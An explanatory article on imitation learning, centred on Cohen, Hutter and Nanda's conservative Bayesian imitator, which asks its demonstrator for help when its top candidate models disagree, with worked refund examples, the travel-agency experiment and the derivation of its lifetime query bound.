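# Imitation learners that ask the demonstrator when their models disagree

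## Why would an imitator need to ask for help?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by observing a demonstrator, usually a human, who already knows the task. Engineers use it when showing a task is easier than defining what counts as doing it well, as with driving a car, gripping an object with a robot arm or continuing a text. Most imitation learners study a fixed set of recordings and then work alone. Others let the demonstrator decide when they cannot tell what the demonstrator would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes one such learner, the conservative Bayesian imitator, which acts alone only to the extent that its plausible models of the demonstrator agree.

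One of the paper's examples is a sales representative at a software company who deals with potential clients by email. Suppose the company wants a program to take over part of her correspondence. She is the demonstrator and the program is the imitator. On every step, one of them sends a message, which is the action, and then an observation comes back, such as an answer, a complaint, or a week of silence. The history is the full record up to a given step, including who chose each action. A policy is a rule that gives, for every history, a probability for each possible next action. The representative has a policy, although she could never write it down, and since it may depend on the whole history, it can change as she gains experience or loses patience. A query is a step on which she chooses the action instead of the program. She writes the email, the client receives it, and the program learns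 from what she wrote.

### Learning from recordings

The simplest way to build the imitator is behaviour cloning. The company gathers the representative's old correspondence, fits a model that predicts her next message from the exchange so far, and lets the model write. This is ordinary supervised learning, the technique behind programs that label photographs, except that a wrong email changes what the model has to respond to next. If the model quotes a price that she would never have quoted, the client writes back about that price, and the model has to guess at an answer because her files contain no similar exchange. A second bad guess takes the conversation even further from the data, a problem researchers call compounding error.

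Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a classical bound on how much worse a cloned policy can do than its demonstrator, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If the clone picks a wrong action at rate ε in the situations the demonstrator encounters, the task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then the clone's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. T is squared because the clone has T chances to make a mistake, and up to T steps may go wrong after each one.

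Take an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps. Along the demonstrator's own path the clone makes 0.1 mistakes on average, while the bound allows 10. Ross and colleagues quote a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen that gets quite close to it. The expected number of mistakes there is T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε), which comes to about 4.7 for 100 steps and 17.7 for 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. (The formula fits a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip happens to put it right.)

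Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first fits a policy to a recording of the demonstrator performing the task. Then the learner performs the task, the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the action she would have taken, and the learner refits its policy to the old and new data together. After many rounds, the data cover the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to. The bound on the extra cost becomes roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate on those situations and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the representative can repair a bad email within two messages, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If the client leaves for good, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

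DAgger remains a standard method in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), though the survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that its bounds depend on how low an error the learner can achieve in the situations it visits. A DAgger label also differs from a query as defined above, because in the simplest form of the algorithm the learner's own action takes effect and the demonstrator's correction only enters the training data. The correction therefore comes too late to stop the client from reading the bad email.

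### When the length of the task stops mattering

The quadratic bound long made cloning look inherently worse than interactive methods. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that much of the gap came from how earlier analyses trained and measured the clone. Their clone minimises the logarithmic loss, which means it picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest joint probability. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and her policy is among the |Π| policies that the learner can represent. Let n be the number of recorded episodes and R the largest total reward that an episode can bring. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone then falls short of the demonstrator by at most 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, a bound in which T does not appear. With 1,000 policies, 1,000 recorded episodes, a reward of 1 for a closed sale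 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.085, however many messages a negotiation takes.

The proof looks at whole episodes instead of single steps. The clone and the demonstrator follow the same path until the first step on which they differ, so the chance of their ever differing is the same whether it is measured along her path or the clone's. Recordings of her path are therefore enough to estimate that chance, and differing loses at most R. T²ε is still a correct bound for a given ε, but the logarithmic loss directly controls the chance of differing anywhere in an episode, whereas the older analysis had to add up T separate risks.

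This depends on several conditions. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to the episode length, which is still better than growing with its square. If the policy has a separate rule for every step, ln|Π| also grows with T, which adds another factor of T. If the demonstrator acts at random, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n, and the number of episodes needed can again grow as T² when every step carries a reward. But Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no interactive learner does better in general, which leaves an imitator little reason to ask for help.

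Later work has found several cases where that conclusion fails. It can fail when labels are counted by single decisions instead of whole episodes. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, show that asking about one decision at a time then beats cloning if mistakes are easy to repair and a live answer takes not much more effort than a recorded one. On several of four simulated robot tasks, their method matched or beat cloning with half the labels. The conclusion can also fail when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a clone's error can then grow exponentially with T, even in a stable system with a smooth demonstrator. More complicated policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, or more widely spread recordings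 can prevent this.

Mistakes by the demonstrator can do as much harm. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppose that a fraction of the recorded actions is noise, and that the learner's goal is to do as well as the demonstrator would without the noise. Once that fraction exceeds roughly 1/T, a learner that has only recordings needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with T. If the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do along its own path, the number grows only polynomially, even though the answers are just as noisy.

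Asking is less certain to help when the learner cannot represent the demonstrator's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the clone's error, measured as a squared distance between distributions over episodes, can then be on the order of T times that of the best policy available. No method that adds up step-by-step losses can avoid this factor, even if it is interactive. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem by using a learner that has to represent only how much reward would follow each action if the demonstrator then carried on, which can be far simpler than her policy. They prove that this is enough for efficient learning if the learner can ask questions, but in general not if it has only recordings.

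### A world that does not restart

All these results assume that the task comes in episodes that each start afresh. DAgger needs the learner itself to run many episodes. Its basic guarantee for finite data requires on the order of T² ln(1/δ) of them, which is about 30,000 for T = 100 and δ = 0.05, before any constant factor. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2022 that all existing formal work on imitation made this assumption. They write that a driving program has a restarting environment if it gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car.

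Clients talk to one another and markets shift, so the company can't simply count each past client as a separate episode. If the next client were a fresh draw from the same population, and nothing that happened with one client affected another, a thousand past relationships would be a thousand episodes, and the better bounds for cloning could apply. A simulator would help only if it reproduced the many different things that clients turn out to need, and Cohen and colleagues think no simulator could do that for this job.

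Without restarts, training can never safely end, because the imitator's actions keep producing situations unlike the earlier ones. The imitator's errors also have to be small over its whole lifetime, not just eventually, because an email that loses the client in the first week still matters in the fifth year.

Trial and error also stops working when a mistake can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell them apart from anything it observes beforehand. Any rule it follows will therefore do badly in some possible world. Asking a mentor who knows the answer just once solves the problem. Plaut and colleagues note that much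 of learning theory avoids the problem by comparing the agent only with what was still possible from its current state. By that measure, an agent in Hell is perfect, since all actions there are equally bad.

The imitator therefore has to get help before it acts, so it needs a way to detect when it cannot predict what the demonstrator would do.

### Candidate models and their weights

An imitator can use Bayesian learning to infer the demonstrator's policy. It starts with a list of candidate models, each a hypothesis about that policy. Each model has a prior weight, which is the imitator's credence in it before seeing any data. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior weights. The weights don't change when the imitator chooses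 the action itself, because its own choices are not evidence about the demonstrator.

Suppose two models predict how the representative responds when clients ask for discounts. The generous model gives a probability of 0.8 that she grants a request, the strict model gives 0.2, and both start with a weight of 0.5. When she grants a request, each weight is multiplied by the probability its model gave to that action. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. She grants another, and the weights move to about 0.94 and 0.06. Then she refuses one, and they return to 0.8 and 0.2. Neither weight reaches zero, because both models gave some probability to everything she did. If a model gave probability 0 to an action she took, its weight would immediately fall to zero.

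Realizability is the assumption that one of the candidate models is exactly the demonstrator's policy. Cohen and colleagues make this easier to satisfy by allowing a countably infinite list of models, such as every computer program that computes a policy, with more prior weight on shorter programs. They concede that the assumption will still not hold in many real settings. If the representative actually grants half of all requests at random, both models above are wrong, and the weight swings between them forever, often strongly favoring one.

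### Randomness and ignorance

Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of 0.5 to the demonstrator granting the next discount. It might be certain that she decides such requests on a whim and says yes half the time. Or it might have two equally weighted models, one in which she always grants them and one in which she never does. In the first case, asking her settles this request but teaches the imitator nothing about the next one, so it can imitate her just as faithfully by tossing a coin. In the second case, one answer rules out one of the models. Because the averaged probability is 0.5 in both cases, the imitator has to keep its models separate and ask only when they disagree.

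A toy example by Cohen and colleagues shows why an imitator should match the probabilities of the demonstrator's choices. A demonstrator at a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients. She intuitively includes each feature, such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes, with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client's taste for variety. A client quits once the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. Suppose a client wants a star two times in three. An imitator that always chose the likelier option would include a star every time, and each recommendation would be 1.5 times as likely under "always" as under "two in three". After twelve recommendations the ratio would be about 130, so the client would quit. An imitator that asked for help whenever it could not predict the choice would keep the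 client, but it would never stop asking.

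## How does the imitator decide whether to act or ask?

On each step, the conservative Bayesian imitator assigns a deliberately low probability to each action it could take. When its models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

### From weights to a decision

The imitator first brings its weights up to date. Write w(π) for the prior weight of a candidate model π, and π(a | h) for the probability that the model gives to action a after history h. The posterior weight is

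w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × ∏ π(aₖ | hₖ)

where the product runs over the steps k on which the demonstrator chose the action, aₖ is her choice and hₖ is the history before it. The sign ∝ means that the imitator rescales the results to sum to 1.

Next it ranks the models by posterior weight, from w₁ for the heaviest downwards, and picks the ones to take seriously. The model in place n enters the top set if

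wₙ ≥ α(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where α, the caution parameter, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers fix in advance. (A lower α admits more models, which makes the imitator safer but costs more queries.) The heaviest model always enters, because the rule compares it only with itself. Further down the list the weights shrink while the sum grows, so once one model fails the test, all later ones fail too. And since the model in place n holds at most 1/n of the weight counted so far, the top set never has more than 1/α members, even if the full list is infinite.

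*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which inspired the imitator, uses a different cut-off for its cautious, reward-seeking agent. That agent adds models from the top of its ranking until they hold more than a fixed share β of the total weight. If a million models have equal weight, β = 0.95 includes about 950,000 of them, whereas the imitator's α = 0.01 includes 100. But if one model holds 0.96 of the weight and another holds 0.04, only α = 0.01 includes the second.

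For each action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it:

p(a) = min π(a | h), over all models π in the top set

The remainder is the query probability:

θ = 1 − Σ p(a), summed over all actions

The imitator decides with one random draw. It takes action a unaided with probability p(a) and asks the demonstrator with probability θ. If the demonstrator would choose a with probability d(a), then the total probability of a is p(a) + θd(a).

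This rule distinguishes randomness in the demonstrator's choices from the imitator's ignorance about them. In the earlier discount example, θ is 0 if the models agree that the representative decides by whim, and 1 if one model predicts that she always grants the request and the other predicts that she never does.

The imitator can find the top set with a finite search, even with infinitely many models, because a model's unscaled weight can never exceed its prior weight. Once the imitator has the unscaled weight of one model, it can ignore every model whose prior weight is less than α times that number, which leaves a finite list. Cohen and colleagues note that if the models are also limited to programs that run in linear time, a computer can carry out the whole procedure, though it could still take impractically long.

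### An example by hand

A client asks a sales representative for a refund. The representative can pay it, offer a credit towards next year's licence, or forward the request to her manager. The imitator has three models of what she will do.

| Model | Weight | Pay | Credit | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When α is 0.2, A enters automatically. B has 0.3 of the 0.9 that A and B hold together. That is a third, which is more than α, so B enters too. C has only 0.1 of the total, which is less than α, so it stays out. The lowest probabilities that A and B give are 0.5 for paying, 0.2 for the credit and 0.1 for forwarding. These add up to 0.8, so θ is 0.2.

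Models A and B both give a refund as the most likely action, but they disagree about how often the representative pays one, so the imitator still asks her one time in five. If A is right, the client gets a refund with a total probability of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64, a credit with 0.24 and a forwarded request with 0.12. If the representative handled every request herself, those probabilities would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

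With α = 0.05, C is included too. C assigns zero probability to paying and to a credit, so both minimums fall to 0. The minimum for forwarding stays at 0.1, so θ rises to 0.9. A model with a tenth of the weight can therefore stop the imitator from doing almost anything alone.

Now suppose the imitator asks and the demonstrator pays. Model C assigned paying a probability of 0, so its weight falls to 0, while the weights of A and B move to about 0.74 and 0.26. If the same request came in again, the query probability θ would be 0.2 for either value of α, down from 0.9 for the more cautious imitator before this one answer.

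An answer can also make the imitator more doubtful. If the demonstrator had forwarded the request, the weights would have become about 0.32 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.53 for C. With α = 0.2, C would replace B, and θ would rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

Suppose instead that she pays every time the imitator asks about such a request. B then leaves the top set after the third answer if α is 0.2, and after the seventh if α is 0.05. With only A left in the top set, there is no disagreement, so θ is 0 in every situation. Since the weights change only after a query, the imitator never asks again. That is fine if A is the true model, but if B is, she still pays three requests in a row one time in eight, and the imitator would then be stuck with the wrong model for good. This is why Cohen and colleagues recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, which the designers have to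 estimate.

### Other ways to combine the models

The imitator could turn A, B and C into a decision in simpler ways. The table shows how often each would lead it to act unaided or ask the demonstrator on the first refund request.

| Rule | Pay | Credit | Forward | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, α = 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Minimum, α = 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
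| Weighted average | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0 |
| One model drawn by weight | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Heaviest model only | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

In a majority vote, each model votes for the action to which it gives the highest probability. Paying wins whether the votes count equally or are weighted by model, so the imitator would pay every refund, although even A predicts that the demonstrator pays only seven in ten.

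*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel of four language models that votes on each question and abstains unless enough of them agree. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, requiring all four to agree raised accuracy from 95.6% to 99.5%, and the panel still answered 85% of the questions. Requiring agreement suits mathematics problems, which have one right answer. But on the refund, A and B would vote the same way, so a panel of those two would never ask and never learn how often she really pays. Unanimous models can also share a mistake. On GPQA, a harder test, the panel's unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time.

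Cohen and colleagues announced their algorithm in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where one commenter sketched a weighted vote with a safety margin. The rule assumes two possible actions and models that never act at random. For each action, the imitator adds up the prior weights of the models that predict it and have made no mistakes so far. It takes the action with more weight if the lead exceeds the margin or if no mistake-free model predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks. A small group of eccentric models could no longer force a query when the others agreed and held far more weight. But the margin must be at least the combined prior weight of all models that might mispredict on purpose, which the designers would have to know. The commenter thought that extending the rule to random behaviour was mostly a technical matter, but gave no proof.

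The action probabilities in the weighted average always sum to 1, however much the models disagree, so their sum can't signal when to ask. Averaging also lets C raise the chance of forwarding from 0.1 to 0.19. For prediction alone, few methods do better than averaging. If the demonstrator acts on every step, the usual limit on averaging's total error grows with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the true model's prior weight, while the limit for following the model with the most weight grows with 1/w. For a prior weight of one in a million, 1/w is a million and its logarithm is about 14. But a limit on total error doesn't rule out a single error that loses a client.

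Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare averaging over theories to a committee vote in which the one member with the correct theory may be outvoted. To estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, they look for a plausible theory that rates harm as likely and use its estimate as an upper bound. The imitator takes the lowest probability instead, because it estimates how likely the demonstrator is to choose an action. This requires no definition of harm, and it underestimates the probability of every action, including harmful ones.

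Sampling one model by weight and acting on its prediction gives the same probabilities as averaging the models, provided that the imitator samples again at every step. If it kept the same model for a whole client relationship, one client in ten would have every refund request forwarded. Following only the model with the highest weight works perfectly if that model is right, but the imitator never asks, so it won't find out if the model is wrong.

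Taking the minimums only makes the imitator cautious if the missing probability goes to the demonstrator. Rescaling the minimums to sum to 1 instead would save the demonstrator's time, and with α = 0.2 it gives probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, which look harmless. But with α = 0.05, forwarding is the only action whose minimum is above 0, so the imitator would forward every request, even though A and B both give forwarding a probability of just 0.1.

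### Applying the minimum to whole emails

The representative could write so many different emails that no computer can list them all and add up their minimums. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gets around this with an algorithm for combining several language models without knowing which of them are safe. When set to be very cautious, the algorithm produces each output with the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, and otherwise abstains. This is the imitator's rule, except that the models are fixed and carry no weights, and the algorithm learns nothing when it abstains.

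The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives it, divided by the models' average probability for it. With A and B, the algorithm draws "pay" with probability 0.6 and accepts it with probability 0.5/0.6, so it pays with probability 0.5. It gives the credit with probability 0.2 and forwards with probability 0.1. It rejects its draw with the remaining probability of 0.2, which equals θ. The algorithm has to evaluate only the output it drew, however many other outputs are possible.

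Kalai and colleagues also call it a crucial limitation that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Two models may both predict that the representative would pay the refund but word the email differently. No particular email is likely under both, so the minimums are tiny and the imitator asks almost every time. If the designers treat the decision to pay as the action and leave the wording to a separate program, the models agree again, but nothing checks the wording.

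### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on the travel agency described earlier. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, so a model of the demonstrator is a list of twelve probabilities, one per feature for each of the three clients. Each probability can take three values, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 models. On each step, the first client needs a recommendation with probability 1/4, and the other two with probability 1/16 each. On all other steps there is nothing to do and every model predicts this, so the imitator has no reason to ask.

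Each test run lasted 2¹⁵ = 32,768 steps, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the imitator averaged 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, and no client quit. About three eighths of the steps, or 12,288, call for a recommendation, so the demonstrator had to make roughly 4% of the recommendations herself.

All the models start with equal weight, so all of them enter the top set. For any feature, some model gives a probability of only 1/3 to including it, and another gives a probability of 0 to leaving it out. Only the recommendation that includes all four features has a minimum probability above 0. That minimum is (1/3)⁴ = 1/81, so the imitator asks with a probability of 80/81. An averaging imitator would leave out the Michelin star with a probability of 1/3 on its first recommendation, and a client who always wants a star would then quit immediately.

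Cohen and colleagues also publish the weights at step 1,000 of one run, from which it can be inferred that the demonstrator had by then made 44 recommendations for the second client. The true model, which also has the largest weight, gives a probability of 0.222 to a restaurant that has a star and photographs well but has neither many vegetarian dishes nor unfamiliar local specialities. Another model gives local specialities a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/3, which lowers the figure to 0.111. This second model is about four million times less likely than the true one, but α is so small that it is still in the top set, so the imitator uses 0.111. Repeating the calculation for all sixteen possible recommendations gives θ ≈ 0.63, so even after 44 examples the imitator would ask about this client about 63% of the time.

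Given this, the reported average of 487 queries is about what one would expect. Suppose a client wants a feature two times in three, and a rival model assigns it a probability of one in three. Each choice the demonstrator makes either halves or doubles the rival's weight relative to the true model's. On average there are two halvings for every doubling, so the net effect is one halving per three choices. The rival drops out when the true model's weight is about 10¹⁴ times its own, which takes between 46 and 47 net halvings, or about 140 choices. Three clients therefore need about 420. The total can be higher because each client may have several such features, and the slowest one to resolve determines how many choices that client needs.

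The clients, by contrast, quit at a ratio of 100. The imitator keeps asking long after a client would have become sure, which helps explain why none left. Most of the queries therefore went toward ruling out models that were already extremely unlikely.

The experiment shows that a computer can run the rule, and that in an easy case the imitator soon acts without asking nearly all the time. The case is easy partly because the true policy is guaranteed to be one of the models. The features are also independent, so the program can track 36 numbers instead of half a million weights. With far more complicated models, even finding the top set could be impractical.

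The test also leaves out the difficulty that the algorithm was designed for, because a bad recommendation can make a client quit but never leads to an unfamiliar situation. Requests arrive at random, whatever the imitator recommended before, and only three situations call for a decision, each coming up about 2,000 times or more. Cohen and colleagues report no comparison with an imitator that averages its models or follows the heaviest one, so the test doesn't measure how much the minimum rule contributed. Twenty runs without a lost client are also too few to show that losses are rare. If the imitator lost a client in 14% of runs, 20 runs without a loss would still happen about one time in twenty.

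## How often will it ask over its lifetime?

In the travel-agency test, the imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Cohen and colleagues also prove that queries become rare in any environment and with any demonstrator, as long as the demonstrator's true policy is one of the candidate models. They describe their results as the first finite error bounds for an agent in a fully general environment. Earlier results applied only in the limit of infinite time.

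Their Theorem 1 adds up the cubes of the query probabilities over the imitator's whole lifetime:

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ s, where s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

|A| is the number of actions, w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator, and α is the caution parameter. E stands for the average over all the ways the run could go, so a single unlucky run can exceed s.

### What a finite sum of cubes allows

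The imitator may keep asking forever, as long as it asks less and less often. Suppose the query probability on step t is 1/t^0.4. The cubes of these probabilities are 1/t^1.2, and their sum never exceeds about 5.6, however long the run lasts. The expected number of queries is about 6,600 in the first million steps and about 26,400 in the first ten million, and it grows without limit.

We can't tell from the theorem when the queries will come. The query probability θ can stay near 0 for a year and jump to 1 when a client raises something new. But the expected number of steps with θ of at least 1/2 is at most 8s, because each one adds at least 1/8 to the sum.

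A bound on the number of queries follows in two lines. The expected number in t steps is the expected sum of the θs. For numbers that aren't negative, the cube of the average is never more than the average of the cubes. (The average of 0 and 1 is 0.5, whose cube is 0.125, while their cubes average 0.5.) Over t steps the cubes average at most s/t, so θ averages at most (s/t)^(1/3), and

expected queries in t steps ≤ t × (s/t)^(1/3) = t^(2/3) × s^(1/3)

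If the run is eight times as long, the bound on the number of queries is four times as large, so the bound on the average query rate halves.

Since the imitator can't ask more than once per step, this bound is uninformative until t exceeds s. Suppose that in the refund example, which has three actions, model A is the true one and has a prior weight of 0.6. With α = 0.05, s is 3 × 8,000 × 52 = 1,248,000. The representative would have to receive about 1.25 million refund requests before the theorem ruled out the imitator asking about every one, and 1.25 billion before it guaranteed an average rate of 10%. The imitator would actually ask far less, because each answer shrinks B's weight relative to A's by about 9% on average. B would leave the top set after roughly 25 answers, and the queries would stop.

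### Why the top models must come to agree

The proof begins with an easier problem, in which a predictor only observes. A source produces an endless sequence of symbols, and one of the candidate models describes the source exactly. Every symbol counts as evidence. A model's unscaled weight is its prior weight times the probability it gave to all the symbols so far. For a given number n, R is the sum of the n largest unscaled weights.

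R is at least w times the probability that the true model assigned to the record so far, because either the true model is among the top n, or each of those n models has at least as much weight as it does.

One way to predict the next symbol from R is to divide the value R would have after each possible symbol by its current value. These ratios would sum to 1 if the same n models stayed on top whatever came next, but each symbol can bring different models to the top, so the sum can be larger. For example, if n is 1 and there are two models with equal weight, one predicting 0 with probability 1 and the other predicting 1 with probability 1, then R is 1/2 now and will be 1/2 after either symbol. Both ratios are therefore 1, and they sum to 2. The excess is the amount by which the sum is greater than 1.

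Lemma 7 of the paper shows that the expected excess, summed over all time, is at most 1/w. The excess after a given record is the growth in R divided by R. Its expected value is the sum, over all possible records, of the excess times the record's true probability. R is at least w times the true probability, so this sum is at most 1/w times the total growth in R over all records. When these bounds are added over successive steps, the intermediate totals cancel, leaving only the last total minus the first. The last total can't exceed 1, because the unscaled weights of all the models, over all records of a given length, add up to exactly 1.

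The imitator has to choose its models before it sees the next action, so the relevant quantity is the ordinary weighted average of the current top n models. For every symbol, this average is no higher than the ratio above, so the gaps between them add up to the excess, which is at most 1/w in total. The same holds for the gaps between the ratios and a version of them rescaled to sum to 1. The ordinary average is therefore within a total distance of 2/w of the rescaled ratios (Lemma 8).

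Lemma 9 compares the rescaled ratios with the true probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the true probability divided by the predicted one. Logarithms turn products into sums, so over a whole run these logarithms add up to the logarithm of the record's true probability divided by R, which is at most ln(1/w). The rescaling adds at most the excess, so the total is at most 1/w + ln(1/w).

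Theorem 10 combines these pieces to bound the total error of the weighted average of the top n models. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probability of each symbol, summed over all symbols. The expected total over all steps is at most 6/w + 3 for any n.

An average of several models' predictions can be accurate even when one of the models is not. If the nth-ranked model holds a share φ of the top n models' total weight, the top-n average is φ times that model's prediction plus (1 − φ) times the average of the n − 1 models above it. Both averages approach the truth, so the model must too, but its error can be much larger than theirs. With a share of 1%, a model that is off by 0.1 moves the average by only 0.001.

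A model is in the top set only if its share is at least α, so its error is at most about 1/α times the errors of the two averages. Squaring this gives a factor of 1/α². The top set has at most 1/α members, so summing over them adds a third factor of 1/α. With the constants included, the squared errors of all top-set models sum to at most α⁻³(24/w + 12), which is the first part of Theorem 6.

For each action, the lowest probability comes from one of these models, so it also approaches the true probability. The query probability θ is the probability missing from these minimums, which is the sum of |A| gaps, one for each action. Since the square of a sum of |A| numbers is at most |A| times the sum of their squares, the values of θ² add up to at most s. The squared query probabilities would therefore have a finite sum if the imitator could watch the demonstrator decide on every step.

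### Why squares become cubes

The imitator learns what the demonstrator would do only when it asks. Cohen and colleagues handle this by treating the whole history as the sequence to be predicted, including who chose each action, what the action was and what observation followed. Each candidate model then predicts how the whole history would go if that model were the demonstrator.

These predictions differ only in what the demonstrator does when the imitator asks her. Every model gives the same probability of a query, because the imitator computes it from the history alone. The models also give the same predictions for what the imitator does unaided and how the environment responds. On any step, the squared difference between the models is θ², but the difference shows up in the data only with probability θ. The step therefore contributes θ × θ² = θ³ to the total on average, and Theorem 1 follows.

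The cube makes the limit on queries weaker. A finite sum of squares would have limited them to t^(1/2) × s^(1/2), which grows more slowly with t. When the imitator asks about a disagreement one time in a hundred, it waits a hundred steps on average for each answer, so small disagreements can last a long time.

### Why the bound grows with 1/w

The part of this proof about sequences extends earlier work on predictors that trust a single model. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) proves that the squared errors of a predictor that follows its heaviest model add up to at most 21/w. It also cites Solomonoff's bound of ln(1/w) for a predictor that averages its models. If every model is in the sum, no symbol can bring a new one into it, so the excess is zero and only the logarithm from Lemma 9 is left. The imitator uses a changing selection of models, so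 its bound has to include the excess.

Poland and Hutter illustrate the difference with an example in which N models have equal weights and the source produces only 1s. One model always predicts 1. Each of the others switches from predicting 1s to predicting 0s at a different step. At each step, exactly one remaining model predicts a 0, until only the correct model is left.

A predictor that compares only the heaviest model for each symbol finds a tie every time, so it gives each symbol a probability of one half. Its squared error is 1/2 per step, or about 500,000 in total with a million models. An averaging predictor gives the dissenting model only its small share of the weight, so its total error stays below 1.3. If α is low enough to admit all the models, the conservative imitator asks on every one of these steps, because a single dissenting model reduces every minimum to 0, whatever its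 weight. The imitator makes N − 1 queries, which is almost exactly 1/w, so the dependence on 1/w comes partly from the minimum rule and not just from the method of proof.

The factor α⁻³ makes the bound much larger. Theorem 1 holds for any α, but the designers must set α below w to keep the imitator from settling on a wrong model. If they choose α = w/100, then s is about 24 million × |A|/w⁴, which is why Cohen and colleagues call the bound "effectively quartic" in 1/w.

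In that case, halving w multiplies s by 16 and the bound on queries by about 2.5. If the prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, ten more bits in the true model multiply the bound by about 10,000. A 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen typed characters, would have a weight of roughly 10⁻³⁰, and s would exceed 10¹²⁷.

Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness of their approach. They found only one, rather roundabout, way to prove a bound, and they don't know whether a better one is possible. In the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, they said they thought the bounds could be much tighter and asked readers for help.

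### The bound and the travel agency

Cohen and colleagues don't work out s for the travel agency, but the arithmetic is simple. There are 17 actions, which are the sixteen possible recommendations and doing nothing. With α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights for all 531,441 models, which fits the weights they publish, s is

17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰

For a run of 32,768 steps, the theorem therefore allows up to 6 × 10¹⁹ queries, while the imitator made about 487. The bound on the average rate, (s/t)^(1/3), falls below 1 only after 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps, which at one step per second would take more than 10³² times the age of the universe.

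The sum of cubes must have been far below s. Since θ is at most 1, θ³ is never more than θ, so the cubes added up to at most about 487 on average during the test. The proved figure is at least 47 orders of magnitude higher.

Most of this gap comes from α, because the factor α⁻³ contributes 42 of the 50 orders of magnitude in s. But the number of queries the imitator needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The reasoning that gave about 420 queries for α = 10⁻¹⁴ gives about 270 for α = 10⁻⁹, a value still almost 2,000 times below w. Lowering α from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁴ would add around 150 queries but make the bound on queries 100,000 times as large.

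Part of the slack is easy to remove, because the proof allows for 1/α models in the top set, here 10¹⁴, while the test has only 531,441 models. Using 531,441 instead brings s down to about 10⁴², which is still no use in practice.

The dependence on 1/w is also too pessimistic for a case like this one, where each feature of a recommendation is like a toss of a biased coin. Poland and Hutter (2006) study such sources in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*. They find that following the heaviest model can still produce a total error on the order of 1/w, but that for certain important sets of models the error is about as small as for averaging.

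Poland and Hutter's 2005 paper illustrates the bad cases with a fair coin. The rival models give heads a probability of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each halfway between the previous one and the true value of 1/2. The total error grows in proportion to the number of models, but it is made up of tiny errors spread over an enormous number of steps, which Poland and Hutter consider tolerable in practice. In the travel agency, the possible probabilities are far apart, so a wrong model soon loses its weight. However, these results concern predictors that follow the heaviest model, and nobody has yet shown that they also hold for the minimum rule.

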